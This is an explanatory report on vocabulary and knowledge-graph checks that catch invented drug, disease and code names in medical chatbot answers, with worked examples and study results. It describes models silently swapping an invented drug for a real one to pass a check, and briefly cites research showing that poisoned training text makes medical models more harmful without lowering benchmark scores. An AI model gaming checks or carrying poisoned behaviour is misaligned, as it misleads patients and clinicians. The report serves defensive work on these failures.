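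The same organisations can take decades to list a condition that nobody considers urgent. Doctors had described severe low blood sugar after gastric bypass surgery by 2005. ICD-10-CM gained dedicated codes for low blood sugar after weight-loss and other operations, E89.830 and E89.838, only on 1 October 2026, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* (2026). Until then, doctors had to use a more general code. The release interval accounts for only a few months of that delay, so the formula is a poor guide when years pass before someone proposes a code.

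### When a disease changes its name

A checker can wrongly flag a disease that has been in its vocabulary for decades if the disease gets a new name. In November 2022 the World Health Organization adopted "mpox" as the preferred name for monkeypox and recommended using both names for a year. A checker with an older vocabulary would have flagged "mpox", and one that kept only the preferred name would later have flagged "monkeypox". A checker has to accept both names, because patients will use the old one for many years and it will remain in older records and the text that models learned from.

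Mpox and monkeypox are the same disease, so an editor can record them as synonyms. Fatty liver disease is harder because its definition changed along with its name. In June 2023 an international group of liver societies replaced "non-alcoholic fatty liver disease" with "metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease", or MASLD. Unlike the old diagnosis, MASLD requires at least one metabolic risk factor, such as obesity or high blood pressure. An existence check can accept both names, but software that silently replaced one with the other could give a few patients a diagnosis whose definition they don't meet.

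The maintainers' history files can help identify former names. When the National Library of Medicine (NLM) decides that two RxNorm concepts mean the same thing, it merges them, keeps one code active and records the change. NLM also publishes a file of all the names, concepts and codes dropped from the UMLS since 2004. A developer should mark names from these files as former, not current, because editors also remove entries that they created by mistake.

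### What a slow list keeps out

The delay in listing new terms causes false alarms about Foundayo, but it also gives editors time to catch fake diseases planted on the web. Chatbots picked up one such hoax, bixonimania, within weeks. A vocabulary that added disease names from the web that quickly would have listed it too, and the checker would have confirmed it as real.

But the delay alone does little good. A list that adds every submitted name after six months will still add a hoax that nobody has exposed by then. The protection comes from the editors' review and from entry rules such as Orphanet's. Foundayo could enter RxNorm within weeks without much risk because the FDA had already examined the drug and its manufacturer. Speeding up a list is therefore safest where a trustworthy institution has already checked the entries, which is common for drugs and rare for diseases.

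### Shortening the wait

A developer can get drug names for the checker directly from the regulator. The FDA's yearly list of new drugs gives each drug's name, active ingredient and approval date, and the FDA's electronic drug labels are public. FDA's *FOUNDAYO (orforglipron) tablets, for oral use* (2026) has an effective date of 1 April, the day the drug was approved. The yearly list covers only drugs that are entirely new to the American market, so the checker would also need the labels to recognise a new brand of an old drug.

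National Drug Codes, which identify drug packages, cover some products that RxNorm does not, but they are weaker evidence. A July 2026 drug-list update from Canvas Medical (2026), which makes electronic record software, includes EverCore tablets and Florentra capsules with a National Drug Code but no RxNorm code. A National Drug Code shows that a company has registered a product, not that the FDA has approved it. Some products with only a National Drug Code may never get a standard RxNorm name because NLM excludes certain kinds of product, so waiting for the next release would not stop a checker from wrongly flagging them as invented.

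New diseases and procedures depend more on provisional entries, which editors publish before the next full edition. SNOMED CT had an interim release for COVID-19, and MeSH's supplementary records can serve a similar purpose. A national centre can also add an urgent concept to its own supplement. These entries have had some review, but an editor working quickly may miss a hoax or have to change the name later.

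A third remedy is to add a verdict of "not yet listed" for terms that are missing from the vocabulary but supported by other evidence. How well this works depends on what evidence is accepted. The table compares how the remedies handle a newly approved drug, a real disease just described in a journal, and bixonimania when two fake preprints supported it.

| Remedy | Foundayo, just after approval | Real disease, just described | Bixonimania, with its preprints |
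|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-approval feed | Accepted | Flagged | Flagged |
| Provisional list | Accepted once an entry appears | Accepted once editors review it | Flagged, unless the hoax fools the editors |
| "Not yet listed", official sources only | Not yet listed | Flagged | Flagged |
| "Not yet listed", papers and preprints count | Not yet listed | Not yet listed | Not yet listed |

Accepting papers and preprints as evidence would avoid wrongly flagging the real disease, but it would also let bixonimania through. Requiring a peer-reviewed paper would have kept bixonimania flagged only until the article in Cureus cited the preprints. A stricter rule could require descriptions of patients by two independent groups. This would exclude papers that only repeat someone else's claim, but it would also keep many real diseases flagged for longer.

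The software should also store the date it first gave a term this label. RxNorm has about a dozen full releases a year, so if a supposed American prescription drug is still missing after a year, its absence is much stronger evidence that something is wrong. A one-year deadline would make little sense for rare diseases, which can remain unlisted for years.

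## Where the check acts and what follows a flag

A developer can place a vocabulary check at five points between a patient's question and the chatbot's reply. The position determines which invented entities the check can stop.

| Position | What goes in | What comes out | Inventions it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's question | The message, before the model reads it | The message with a note on unlisted terms | Terms in the user's message | Misses terms that enter later |
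| Retrieved documents | Web pages or records, before the model reads them | The text with unlisted terms labelled | Terms planted in a web page or record | Long texts produce many false alarms |
| During generation | The model's options for the next piece of a name | Only names from the vocabulary | Any invented name in a restricted field | Replaces an invention with a real neighbour |
| Draft answer | The finished draft | The draft with flags | Any invented name in the draft | The model has already built on the name |
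| Tool call | A term or code that the model looks up | An entry, or a "not found" reply | Any term the model looks up | The model may not look it up |

### Before the model answers

Software that screens the patient's medication list first can give the model the question and a note that RxNorm lists metformin and lisinopril but not dimicillin. Even the general warning that Omar and colleagues added to their prompts reduced errors. A note that names the unlisted term should help more, though their experiment didn't test one.

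If the software checked only the draft, deleting the invented drug name "dimicillin" would leave any paragraphs about penicillins in place. A model can call a lookup tool before it starts writing, but it may skip terms it wrongly treats as familiar unless its instructions require a lookup for every term.

Chatbots sometimes mentioned bixonimania, the fake skin condition, to users who had never typed its name. If a chatbot found the term through a web search, software could have checked the retrieved pages. The software should label unlisted terms rather than delete the pages containing them, because articles that expose the hoax also use the word. If the model learned the term in training, there are no retrieved pages to check.

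Retrieved documents also contain far more terms than a question does. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a page with 200 real medical terms produces one wrong flag on average, and a search that returns ten such pages produces ten.

Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *MedCT*, describe software that acts at this stage for another purpose. Before a model writes a discharge summary, the software links terms in the patient's record to a Chinese vocabulary the team built from SNOMED CT, and adds the linked entities to the prompt. This directs the model towards the important concepts, but it would be a weak warning about an invented one. The invented term would be left off the added list but would still be in the record the model reads. The linker also covers only findings, procedures and body structures, so it would ignore a drug name such as dimicillin.

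Chen and colleagues report that, without the added list, models put a "made-up" medication, cefuroxime, into discharge summaries. Cefuroxime is a real antibiotic, so they presumably mean that the patient had not received it. An existence check would miss that error at any of the five positions.

### Restricting the names a model can write

A language model writes a name in pieces, and before each piece it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Software can block the pieces that would lead to an unlisted name. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) used this method in GENRE, a system that links text to Wikipedia by writing the title of the right article.

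The software stores the allowed names in a prefix tree, which branches wherever two names diverge. Suppose that the list contains only ampicillin, amoxicillin, dicloxacillin and metformin, and that the model splits them as follows:

| Pieces written so far | Pieces the tree allows next |
|---|---|
| None | am, di, met |
| am | pi, oxi |
| am + pi | cillin |
| am + oxi | cillin |
| di | cloxa |
| di + cloxa | cillin |
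| met | formin |

Suppose the model is about to repeat "dimicillin" from the patient's message. It writes "di", which the tree allows, but the tree blocks its preferred continuation, "mi". The only continuation allowed is "cloxa", so the model writes dicloxacillin, a real antibiotic.

GENRE reduces such dead ends with beam search, which keeps several partial names and compares their scores. A name's score is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. The probabilities here are made up:

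| Name | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| dimicillin (blocked) | 0.90 × 0.95 × 1.00 | 0.855 |
| ampicillin | 0.08 × 0.60 × 1.00 | 0.048 |
| amoxicillin | 0.08 × 0.30 × 1.00 | 0.024 |
| metformin | 0.02 × 0.90 | 0.018 |
| dicloxacillin | 0.90 × 0.01 × 1.00 | 0.009 |

The model now answers about ampicillin instead of the nonexistent drug the patient asked about, with no sign of the substitution. A later existence check would pass the answer because ampicillin is a real drug.

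The low winning score suggests that the model would have written something else without the restriction. Software loses this clue if it rescales the probabilities of the allowed options to add up to 1 at every step. After "di", "cloxa" would then have a probability of 1, and dicloxacillin would score 0.90. De Cao and colleagues tried both and found that linking worked better without rescaling. A developer could flag low scores, but a real drug that was rare in the model's training data would probably score low as well.

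Restriction helps when the right name is on the list. GENRE's average F1 on six test sets was 79.6% without restriction, 85.1% when it could write only Wikipedia titles, and 88.8% when it chose from a short list for each mention. These scores cover only mentions that have a Wikipedia article, so they don't measure what happens to a name without one, such as dimicillin. The comparisons of BioGenEL and BioBART, medical linkers that also generate a concept's name, didn't measure this either.

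The method works well with large lists. A tree of about six million Wikipedia titles used about 600 megabytes. At the same size per name, the 18 million names in the UMLS would need about 1.8 gigabytes. The time to write a name depends on its length and the number of partial names the model keeps, not on the size of the list. A developer can also add a name without retraining the model, so the list could have included Foundayo on the day of its approval.

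Ordinary prose is harder to restrict, because the software has to detect where a drug name begins. When GENRE annotates a whole text, it copies the words and opens a marked link after each mention, and the tree restricts only the text inside the link. It would not stop a chatbot from writing "dimicillin" outside such a link. The method therefore suits fixed fields, such as the drug name on an electronic prescription, better than conversation.

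A restricted system also needs a way to return nothing. *Code Like Humans* (2025) describes a medical coding system whose prompt tells the model to answer 0 if no term in the index is relevant. A developer could add a similar "no match" branch to a prefix tree, but the model would still have to choose it over a plausible real name.

### Giving the model a terminology server

A terminology server hosts one or more vocabularies and answers queries from other software. Many servers use FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health data, which gives the queries a common form (*Infherno*, 2025). NHS Scotland runs a server with SNOMED CT, ICD-10 and dm+d (*Terminology Server*, NHS Scotland), so British software could look up a brand such as Monomil XL there.

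Echidna, a server that models can query directly, offers these calls among others:

| Call | What it finds out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Which concept a code or name identifies | 22298006 is myocardial infarction |
| Validate code | Whether a code exists in the vocabulary | 22398006 does not |
| Validate against a value set | Whether a concept belongs to a permitted group | Myocardial infarction is not a body structure |
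| Subsumes | Whether one concept is a kind of another | Type 2 diabetes is a kind of endocrine disorder |
| Translate | The matching code in another vocabulary | From ICD-10-CM to OMOP |

Checking a value set is a ready-made way to compare entity types. *Infherno*, a system that turns clinical notes into FHIR records, gives the example of a body-site field that accepts only body structures.

AI companies now connect their chatbots to such lookups. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare on 11 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*). Anthropic announced that the product's connectors, which give Claude access to outside databases, include one for ICD-10 diagnosis and procedure codes. OpenAI had announced a comparable product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, three days earlier (Hospital Management, *Anthropic advances healthcare presence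 with new AI toolkit*).

The ICD-10 connector can search by description and validate codes, but checking for dimicillin requires a drug list. The connector's codes can also be out of date. Its documentation, *ICD-10 Codes Connector*, lists a local copy of the 2026 code set as the source. That copy would lack E89.830, the code for low blood sugar after weight-loss surgery, which took effect on 1 October 2026.

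SNOMED International built its own connector for Claude. PromptArmor, a security company that tracks connectors, dates it to 23 June 2026. The connector can search for a concept by name and check that a code exists and is active, according to Anthropic's page *SNOMED CT Terminology*. On the same page, Anthropic warns that it can't verify that outside developers' tools will work as intended or stay unchanged.

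The details of a tool's replies matter because the model has to interpret them. IHTSDO's *snowstorm-mcp-server* documents the software behind the connector (IHTSDO is SNOMED International's formal name). If a code is missing, the tool returns a message that it "was not found in this SNOMED CT edition/version" and suggests searching by term. But for a very short term, such as "AD", the tool returns zero results without searching. A notice explains why, but a model that ignored it could treat the abbreviation as meaningless.

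The software's default settings allow ten calls a minute across all users, so checking an answer with 20 terms one at a time would take at least a minute. Its licence terms also bar users without a full SNOMED CT licence from copying codes into a record system, so a hospital using the free tool would need that licence to store the codes in its records.

### How well models use the tools

Kwan (2024) reports in *Large language models are good medical coders, if provided with tools* that GPT-3.5 Turbo alone gave the right ICD-10-CM code for 6 of 100 conditions. It got all 100 right when a search program supplied 15 candidate codes and the model picked the best.

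The published examples help explain the perfect score. They include "Poisoning by aspirin, accidental (unintentional), initial encounter", which reads like an official code description and so was easy for the search program to match. Kwan also gives two accounts of the scoring, one requiring the whole code to match and the other only its main part. The test contained no invented conditions, and a model told to select the most likely of 15 real codes would probably assign one to bixonimania.

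The OMOP system of Ahn and colleagues has stricter instructions. The model must use the search tool, must not make up a concept number, and must explain its choice. In the larger test, the system assigned concepts to eight terms that human experts had left unmapped. The paper counts these as successes, but reviewers did not rate their quality. They could be good matches that the experts missed, or forced matches for terms with no suitable concept.

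In this system the model also interprets each term before searching. It turns "CP" into "chest pain", which is useful, but the same step could turn "dimicillin" into "ampicillin" before the server receives it. A safer design would send the original wording first, then record any change the model makes.

Retrieval can also replace one kind of error with another. Born and colleagues found that models with a search tool almost stopped inventing codes but mostly chose the wrong ones.

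### Comparing a draft with its source

Drug companies collect reports of suspected side effects from many countries as part of pharmacovigilance. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, fine-tuned the language model mT5-XL to translate such reports from Japanese into English for the drug company GSK. Of 210 translations, reviewers found a wrong drug name or wrong drug information in about 60% and rated only 35% clinically accurate.

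The researchers then built a check on the finished translation, which they call MISMATCH:

1. It finds drug names in the Japanese report and the English translation, using GSK's own drug dictionary.
2. It treats a brand name and its generic name as the same drug.
3. It lists every drug that appears in only one of the two texts.
4. If the list contains anything, it takes the report out of normal processing for correction by software or a person.

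A parallel check does the same for side effects, using the roughly 28,000 preferred terms in MedDRA.

In 20 randomly chosen reports, the check caught every drug name that reviewers had marked as a spontaneous hallucination. The sample is small, so even if all 20 reports had contained such a name, the result would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

MISMATCH is also a different test from an existence check. It recognises only names in its dictionary, so it can't see an invented one. The examples below follow from the published design, with the Japanese names given in English:

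| Drugs in the report | Drugs in the translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin | Ampicillin | Flag: each name appears in only one text |
| Amoxicillin | Amoxicillin, ibuprofen | Flag: ibuprofen is only in the translation |
| Amoxicillin | Dimicillin | Flag: amoxicillin is only in the report |
| Amoxicillin | Amoxicillin, dimicillin | No flag |
| Dimicillin | Dimicillin | No flag |

The check is good at catching real drugs that the source doesn't mention, which an existence check would pass. But it catches an invented drug only when that drug replaces a real one. A developer could run both checks on the same draft, provided the existence check has a detector that can find names outside the dictionary.

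Misspellings caused a related problem. If a translation spelled a drug's name correctly in one place and wrongly in another, the comparison matched the correct spelling and missed the wrong one.

The comparison worked less well for side effects, which people often describe in ordinary words. Many reports had a high share of unmatched side effects even when a human had translated them. Sending every unmatched side effect for review would delay many sound translations.

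Hakim and colleagues also tried highlighting the words the model was least certain about. Clinically accurate translations tended to have higher uncertainty scores than inaccurate ones, the opposite of what a reviewer would expect. The researchers suggest that the model may have been overconfident in the cases it got wrong. The model's confidence would have been a poor replacement for the dictionary here.

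### Responses to a flag

The best response depends on who introduced the term and what the answer does with it.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | The user supplied the term and can check it | The user may not know |
| Say that no listing was found | The rest of the answer is still useful | The user may think the term has been proved false |
| Rewrite the draft | The model introduced the term | The model may substitute a real but wrong name |
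| Block the answer | The answer recommends a dose or treatment that depends on the term | The user loses useful advice |
| Refer to a person | An error could cause harm and staff are available | Delay and extra work |

If the software prompts the model to rewrite its answer until every name passes, the model can pass by substituting any listed name. It could change "dimicillin" to "ampicillin", although the patient never mentioned ampicillin. The prompt should instead ask the model to remove the claim or explain the problem. Software should then compare the two drafts, as MISMATCH compares a report with its translation. A drug that appears only in the new draft needs further review.

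Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested how much the response to a flag matters. Their checker compares answers against fixed rules, such as those for format, completeness and tool use, rather than a vocabulary. A flagged answer goes back to the model for repair. If the repair fails, the system either withholds the answer and refers the case to a clinician, or releases the answer anyway.

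With referral, no more than 6% of what users received from any of five models broke the rules. Without it, the rate ranged from 0% to 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at or below 1.5%, while Qwen 2.5 7B had a rate of 44% to 50% even in its best set-up. Qwen repaired fewer than 10% of its flagged answers, largely because it often failed to produce the required format. Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 8B repaired 75% to 96%.

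A withheld answer counts as safe in these figures, but it may not help the patient. An emergency physician reviewed 20 messages the system had sent in place of answers from Llama 3.1 70B. None was potentially harmful, but all lacked critical information, because they mostly told the user to consult a clinician. If a patient takes metformin, lisinopril and an unidentified medicine called dimicillin, it would be better to answer the question about the first two and withhold only the part about dimicillin.

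### Saying "not listed" without saying "does not exist"

A message to this patient could read:

> I couldn't find "dimicillin" in the November 2026 release of RxNorm, a list of drugs sold in the United States. The name may be misspelt, very new or used in another country, or it may not be a real medicine. Could you check the name on the packet, or ask your pharmacist? Until we know what it is, I can't say whether it is safe to take with metformin and lisinopril. This message is not a reason to stop or change any medicine.

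The message names the list and its date so that a pharmacist can repeat the search. It doesn't suggest a similar drug, because a patient who sees "Did you mean ampicillin?" may agree without checking. If the software does offer alternative spellings, the patient should compare them with the name on the packet.

The sentence about safety is there because a search for interactions with an unlisted drug also returns nothing. *Confident but unsupported*, a study of how models assess drug-related liver injury, warns that a model can treat missing evidence as reassurance. If dimicillin were one of the drugs, "I found no interactions between these three medicines" would be literally true, but it would be dangerous if the packet held a real drug under a misspelt name.

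The wording should be firmer when there is positive evidence that a term was invented. A chatbot that finds the coverage of bixonimania can say that a researcher made the condition up to test AI systems, since saying only that it is "not listed in SNOMED CT" would understate what is known.

### Delay and alert fatigue

Where the check acts determines when the user waits. Screening the question delays the first word of the reply. Checking the draft stops the user from watching the answer appear as the model writes it, unless the developer accepts that the software may have to withdraw a sentence the user has already read.

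The delay a check adds depends more on its method than on where it acts. Ahn and colleagues' system took 5.5 seconds per drug term with the search tool and 2.1 seconds without it. In the larger test it averaged 6.2 seconds, so checking 20 terms one after another would take about two minutes. Chen and colleagues' small specialised model linked 51 English hospital notes in 1 minute 40 seconds, or about 2 seconds per note. GPT-4o took about 16 seconds per note and was much less accurate. A developer can spare users most of the delay by first looking for exact matches in a local copy of the vocabulary and sending only the remaining terms to a language model.

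Referral shifts the work of handling flagged answers to staff. In a test of 2,935 scenarios built from hospital records, Wu and colleagues found that 98% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers passed the checker, but only about 36% of the 8B version's did. If a service produces 1,000 answers a day and a clinician needs three minutes to review each one that fails, the larger model would require about 20 reviews a day, or one hour of work, compared with about 640 reviews, or 32 hours, for the smaller one.

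Wu and colleagues warn that heavy referral risks alert fatigue, in which staff see so many warnings that they stop reading them properly. A vocabulary check can limit this by interrupting only for terms that affect a diagnosis, dose or drug interaction, and marking the others in the text. It can also record when a pharmacist identifies an unlisted brand, so the next clinician doesn't get the same warning.

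*Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a review of models in drug safety, advises sending alerts to a clinician and never changing medications automatically. For dimicillin, that means leaving the entry in the patient's record with a query beside it until someone has checked the packet. Deleting the entry could hide a real drug the patient is taking.

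## Which errors the check removes and which remain

The most direct way to measure the effect of a vocabulary check would be to ask the same model the same questions with and without a lookup. Some questions would contain invented terms, and others would need to contain rare real ones. Without the real terms, a system that rejected every unfamiliar name would get a perfect score. The main experiments with invented terms don't make this comparison. Omar and colleagues compared prompts with and without a warning, and Allaf and Ozcan gave their models no web access. Mo and colleagues tested how models handle invented terms without a vocabulary, as did *PhantomBench*. The nearest comparisons come from experiments that gave models some other kind of help.

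### The same task with and without help

In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a language model reviewed 213 prescriptions twice, once unaided and once with information from the drugs' package inserts, the official leaflets that give doses, uses and interactions. Raters then decided which of its comments were hallucinations.

| | Hallucination with inserts | No hallucination with inserts |
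|---|---|---|
| Hallucination without inserts | 9 | 33 |
| No hallucination without inserts | 1 | 170 |

The model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions (19.7%) without the inserts and on 10 (4.7%) with them. The two versions differed on 34 prescriptions, and the inserts helped with 33 of those. If they had made no difference, the split would have been roughly even. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

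(|33 − 1| − 1)² ÷ (33 + 1) = 28.3

Any value above 3.84 is significant by the usual standard, so chance is a very poor explanation.

Without the inserts, the model gave wrong dosing advice 19 times, stated a false use for a drug 7 times and made up a drug interaction 16 times. With them, errors about doses and uses fell from 26 to 2, but interaction errors only halved, to 8. Most of those 8 were in prescriptions with more than two drugs, where the model had to combine several inserts.

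None of the 42 original hallucinations was an invented drug, so an existence check would probably have passed them all. RxNorm could have confirmed the drug names, but it doesn't include recommended doses or drug interactions.

*Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* gives similar examples of wrong answers in which every name was real. It compares GPT-4o's answers with and without text from LiverTox, a reference work on drugs that harm the liver. Without the text, GPT-4o gave the epilepsy drug phenytoin a score of D for its likelihood of causing liver injury. The correct score is A, for a well-known cause. GPT-4o also described the liver injury from ketoconazole, an antifungal, as dose-dependent, when the reaction is unpredictable. With the text, it got both right.

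Other comparisons are less like a vocabulary check. Omar and colleagues added a warning to their prompts that, by the researchers' description quoted in HealthDay, told models to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty. The models could not look anything up, so the improvement came only from greater caution. Born and colleagues gave models a search tool but tested them on codes. In chain-of-verification, a third approach, the model drafts an answer and then checks each factual claim itself. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports results for this method on general questions that ask for a list, such as a list of people.

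| What the model received | Measure | Without it | With it | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package inserts | Prescriptions with a hallucination | 19.7% | 4.7% | Invented names |
| A warning | Planted details accepted | 66% | 44% | Any outside source |
| A SNOMED CT search | Non-existent codes | 11% to 18% | About 0% | Invented names |
| Instructions to check its own draft | False entries per list | 2.95 | 0.68 | Medicine, and any outside source |

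The SNOMED CT search came closest to eliminating the error it targeted, but precision fell from about 70% to between 16% and 20%. A trial that counts only invented names could miss such a drop in precision, so it should also count the real but wrong names that replace the invented ones.

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found that letting models search for information reduced hallucinations but left a substantial number. The researchers suggest that retrieval helps less when a model has difficulty reconciling what it retrieves with what it learned in training. A model that receives a "not found" reply for dimicillin could have the same difficulty, because the name's ending strongly suggests a penicillin.

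### Checking relations as well as names

Software can check some claims, as well as names, against a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities and whose links are relations such as "treats" or "is a symptom of".

Alber and colleagues built a screen of this kind in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They had first shown that a little false medical text in a model's training data can make its answers more harmful without lowering its scores on standard tests. The screen extracts the entities in an answer and the relations between them, matches them to a biomedical knowledge graph, and flags whatever the graph does not support.

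According to Artsi and colleagues, the screen had a recall of 91.9% and an F1 of 85.7%. They also give a precision of 81.3%, but the other two figures imply a slightly lower one:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 ÷ (1.838 − 0.857) = 0.803

At that precision, for every 100 harmful answers, the screen would catch about 92 and wrongly flag about 23 harmless ones. If the test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the screen wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a service where only 1% of answers were harmful, about 4% of the flagged answers would be harmful.

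Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, tested a more elaborate method called FAITH. It uses the 2025AA release of the UMLS, which has more than 23 million relations, and works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o breaks the answer into claims that link two entities, such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis" (a disease of the airways).
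2. The software matches each entity to a UMLS concept, so that "haemoptysis" and "Hemoptysis" count as the same thing.
3. It finds the shortest path between the two concepts in the graph.
4. It scores each claim from −1 to 1 and averages the scores.

The score for a claim is:

claim score = similarity ÷ total cost of the steps on the path

Similarity measures how closely the relations on the path resemble the one in the claim. A step costs more if it leads to a very general concept on the way, because such concepts connect to almost everything. It costs less if its relation often occurs together with the claim's relation. The figures here are made up:

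| Path between the two concepts | Similarity | Total cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct link | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Two steps, through a specific concept | 0.6 | 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2 | 0.27 |
| Two steps, through a very general concept | 0.6 | 4.0 + 1.0 = 5.0 | 0.12 |

The score therefore depends heavily on how closely the two entities are connected, and a false claim can still involve closely connected entities. A drug can have a direct link to a disease because it treats the disease or because patients with the disease must avoid the drug. Only the similarity measure separates the two cases, and it has to distinguish "indication" from "contraindication", which are opposites although the words look alike.

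Zhou and colleagues asked 20 British clinicians to rate answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the official answer key to 16 medical questions. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the ratings, which means they account for about half of the variation in the ratings. The correlation was 0.08 for BLEU-4, a standard measure of how many phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. FAITH's result is good for a method that needs no reference answer, but it is based on at most 48 different answers.

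FAITH was less successful at locating errors. When clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer, FAITH identified those claims with a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%. The marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims in 84% of the flawed answers, though that is easy to achieve if an answer contains only six or seven claims. These figures are well below those for the screen by Alber and colleagues, but that screen had to decide whether an answer was harmful, whereas FAITH had to find one particular claim.

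Nearly half of the worst claims that FAITH found in GPT-4o's answers concerned the signs and features of diseases. A relation check built on SNOMED CT alone would miss many of these errors, because SNOMED CT leaves out features that are typical of a disease but not always present. A check that uses the wider UMLS could catch some of them, since the UMLS also includes the Human Phenotype Ontology.

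Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o either decline to answer or retrieve more information when its FAITH score was low. Both methods improved its results on medical exam questions, and they worked better when triggered by FAITH's scores than by the model's own uncertainty.

### What a relation check does with an invented drug

FAITH labels a claim "unverifiable" if it can't match one of the entities, and leaves it out of the score. If an answer made four true claims about metformin and lisinopril and three claims about an invented drug, dimicillin, FAITH would average the first four and ignore the rest. The answer could then score as highly as one that never mentioned dimicillin.

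FAITH sets aside claims whose entities have no match in the UMLS. This is reasonable for measuring accuracy, because a real entity may be missing from the UMLS, but these claims are the most suspicious ones for anyone trying to catch inventions. The screen by Alber and colleagues flags claims that lack support, which should catch more inventions but also raise more false alarms about new or rare entities. A developer could combine the two approaches by scoring the claims that match and checking whether the unmatched entities exist.

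A wrong match would be worse than no match. If the software linked dimicillin to ampicillin, the claim that dimicillin treats bacterial infections would score well, because ampicillin does treat them. The relation check would then supply evidence for the invented drug.

FAITH also performed worse when Zhou and colleagues randomly deleted 20% of the graph's concepts, or added false links equal in number to 20% of the existing ones. They name missing knowledge as one of the method's main limits and suggest combining several graphs.

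### Types of error and the checks that can catch them

A third kind of check compares the answer with the patient's record. The table shows what each check could catch if it worked as intended.

| Type of error | Example | Existence check | Check of relations | Check against the patient's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | An answer recommends dimicillin | Yes | Only if it flags unmatched terms | Yes, unless the record contains the name too |
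| Near-miss name | "Basilar ganglia" for basal ganglia | Only with strict matching | No, if it links the name to the real structure | Only if the record names the structure correctly |
| Real but wrong entity | A draft lists ampicillin for a patient who takes amoxicillin | No | Usually not | Yes |
| False claim about a real entity | "Monomil XL is an opioid" | No | Yes, if the source records the ingredient | No |
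| Wrong negation | A summary reports chest pain, but the notes record "no chest pain" | No | No | Yes, if it compares negation |
| Wrong patient | A summary includes another patient's penicillin allergy | No | No | Yes |
| Omission | A summary leaves out a heart murmur | No | No | Yes, if it starts from the record |
| Poor judgement | Advice to stop a drug at once when the dose should fall gradually | No | Rarely | Rarely |

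The existence check catches the fewest types of error, but it needs the least information. A chatbot answering the public usually has no patient record to check its answer against, and a graph may contain nothing about the claim.

Relation checks could catch some errors that look harmless. *When helpfulness backfires* used 550 drugs for which each brand name corresponds to one generic name. A message that recommended bevacizumab as a safer alternative to Avastin would contain two real drug names, but RxNorm could show that they refer to the same medicine. Catching other false claims requires more specialised sources. When Mo and colleagues asked OLMo-3-7B about seliciclib, it credited the drug with the targets, trials and evidence of other cancer drugs whose names end in "-ciclib". A graph could catch this error only if it recorded what each of these drugs acts on and which trials tested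 it.

Checks against the record matter most when a model summarises a patient's care. In a study described by Artsi and colleagues, Williams and colleagues examined GPT-4's discharge summaries for 100 emergency visits. They found that 33 summaries were free of errors, while 42 contained hallucinations, 47 had clinically relevant omissions and 10 had other inaccuracies. The model added "headache" where text had been removed from the notes, listed follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged, and left out findings such as a murmur or a cut. An existence check would miss the added headache because the term is in the vocabulary, and it would also miss the invented appointments and the omissions.

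Wrong negation is difficult to catch because a linker can correctly match "chest pain" in both the notes and the summary even when only one of them reports the symptom as present. A program that compared lists of linked concepts, as the drug-safety guardrail MISMATCH does for drug names, would find no difference. To catch the error, it would have to store whether each mention is affirmed or denied, and whether it refers to the patient or to someone else, such as a parent.

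To find omissions, software must start from the patient's information and work out what the answer should contain, because checking the names in an answer can't reveal what is missing. Drug-interaction databases already do this by checking every pair of drugs on a list, which means 45 pairs for a patient taking ten drugs. Artsi and colleagues describe a study by Bischof and colleagues in which a standard method using such databases found 280 clinically relevant interactions in real medication lists, while GPT-4 reported 80. For a group of interactions that can disturb the heart's rhythm, the standard method found 85 and GPT-4 found 8, or 19 when the prompt asked specifically about that risk.

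### Conspicuous errors and plausible ones

One objection to existence checks is that they remove the errors a careful reader would notice anyway and leave the ones that look right. The evaluation of medication reviews in British primary care, *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, seems to support this. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed the records of 277 patients without access to outside sources, and an expert clinician assessed the results. The evaluation sorted its 178 failures as follows:

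| Reason for the failure | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 51 | Advice to withhold methotrexate without asking the specialist who prescribed it |
| Guidelines applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Advice to restart several heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old |
| Misunderstanding of normal practice | 30 | Two strengths of ramipril, combined to make up the right dose, treated as a duplicate |
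| Factual error | 25 | Monomil XL described as an opioid |
| Unsafe order of steps | 23 | Advice to stop a contraceptive before arranging another |

Only five of the 25 factual errors were invented claims about what a medicine contains. Another 11 were wrong thresholds from clinical guidelines, and the others included treating creams as if they affected the whole body the way tablets do. An automatic ingredient lookup could have corrected the five invented claims, about 3% of all failures. Checking only that a name exists would probably have corrected none of them, since Monomil XL is a real brand. The only failure the researchers rated as potentially severe, advice to stop the heart drug verapamil immediately, also contained no invented entity.

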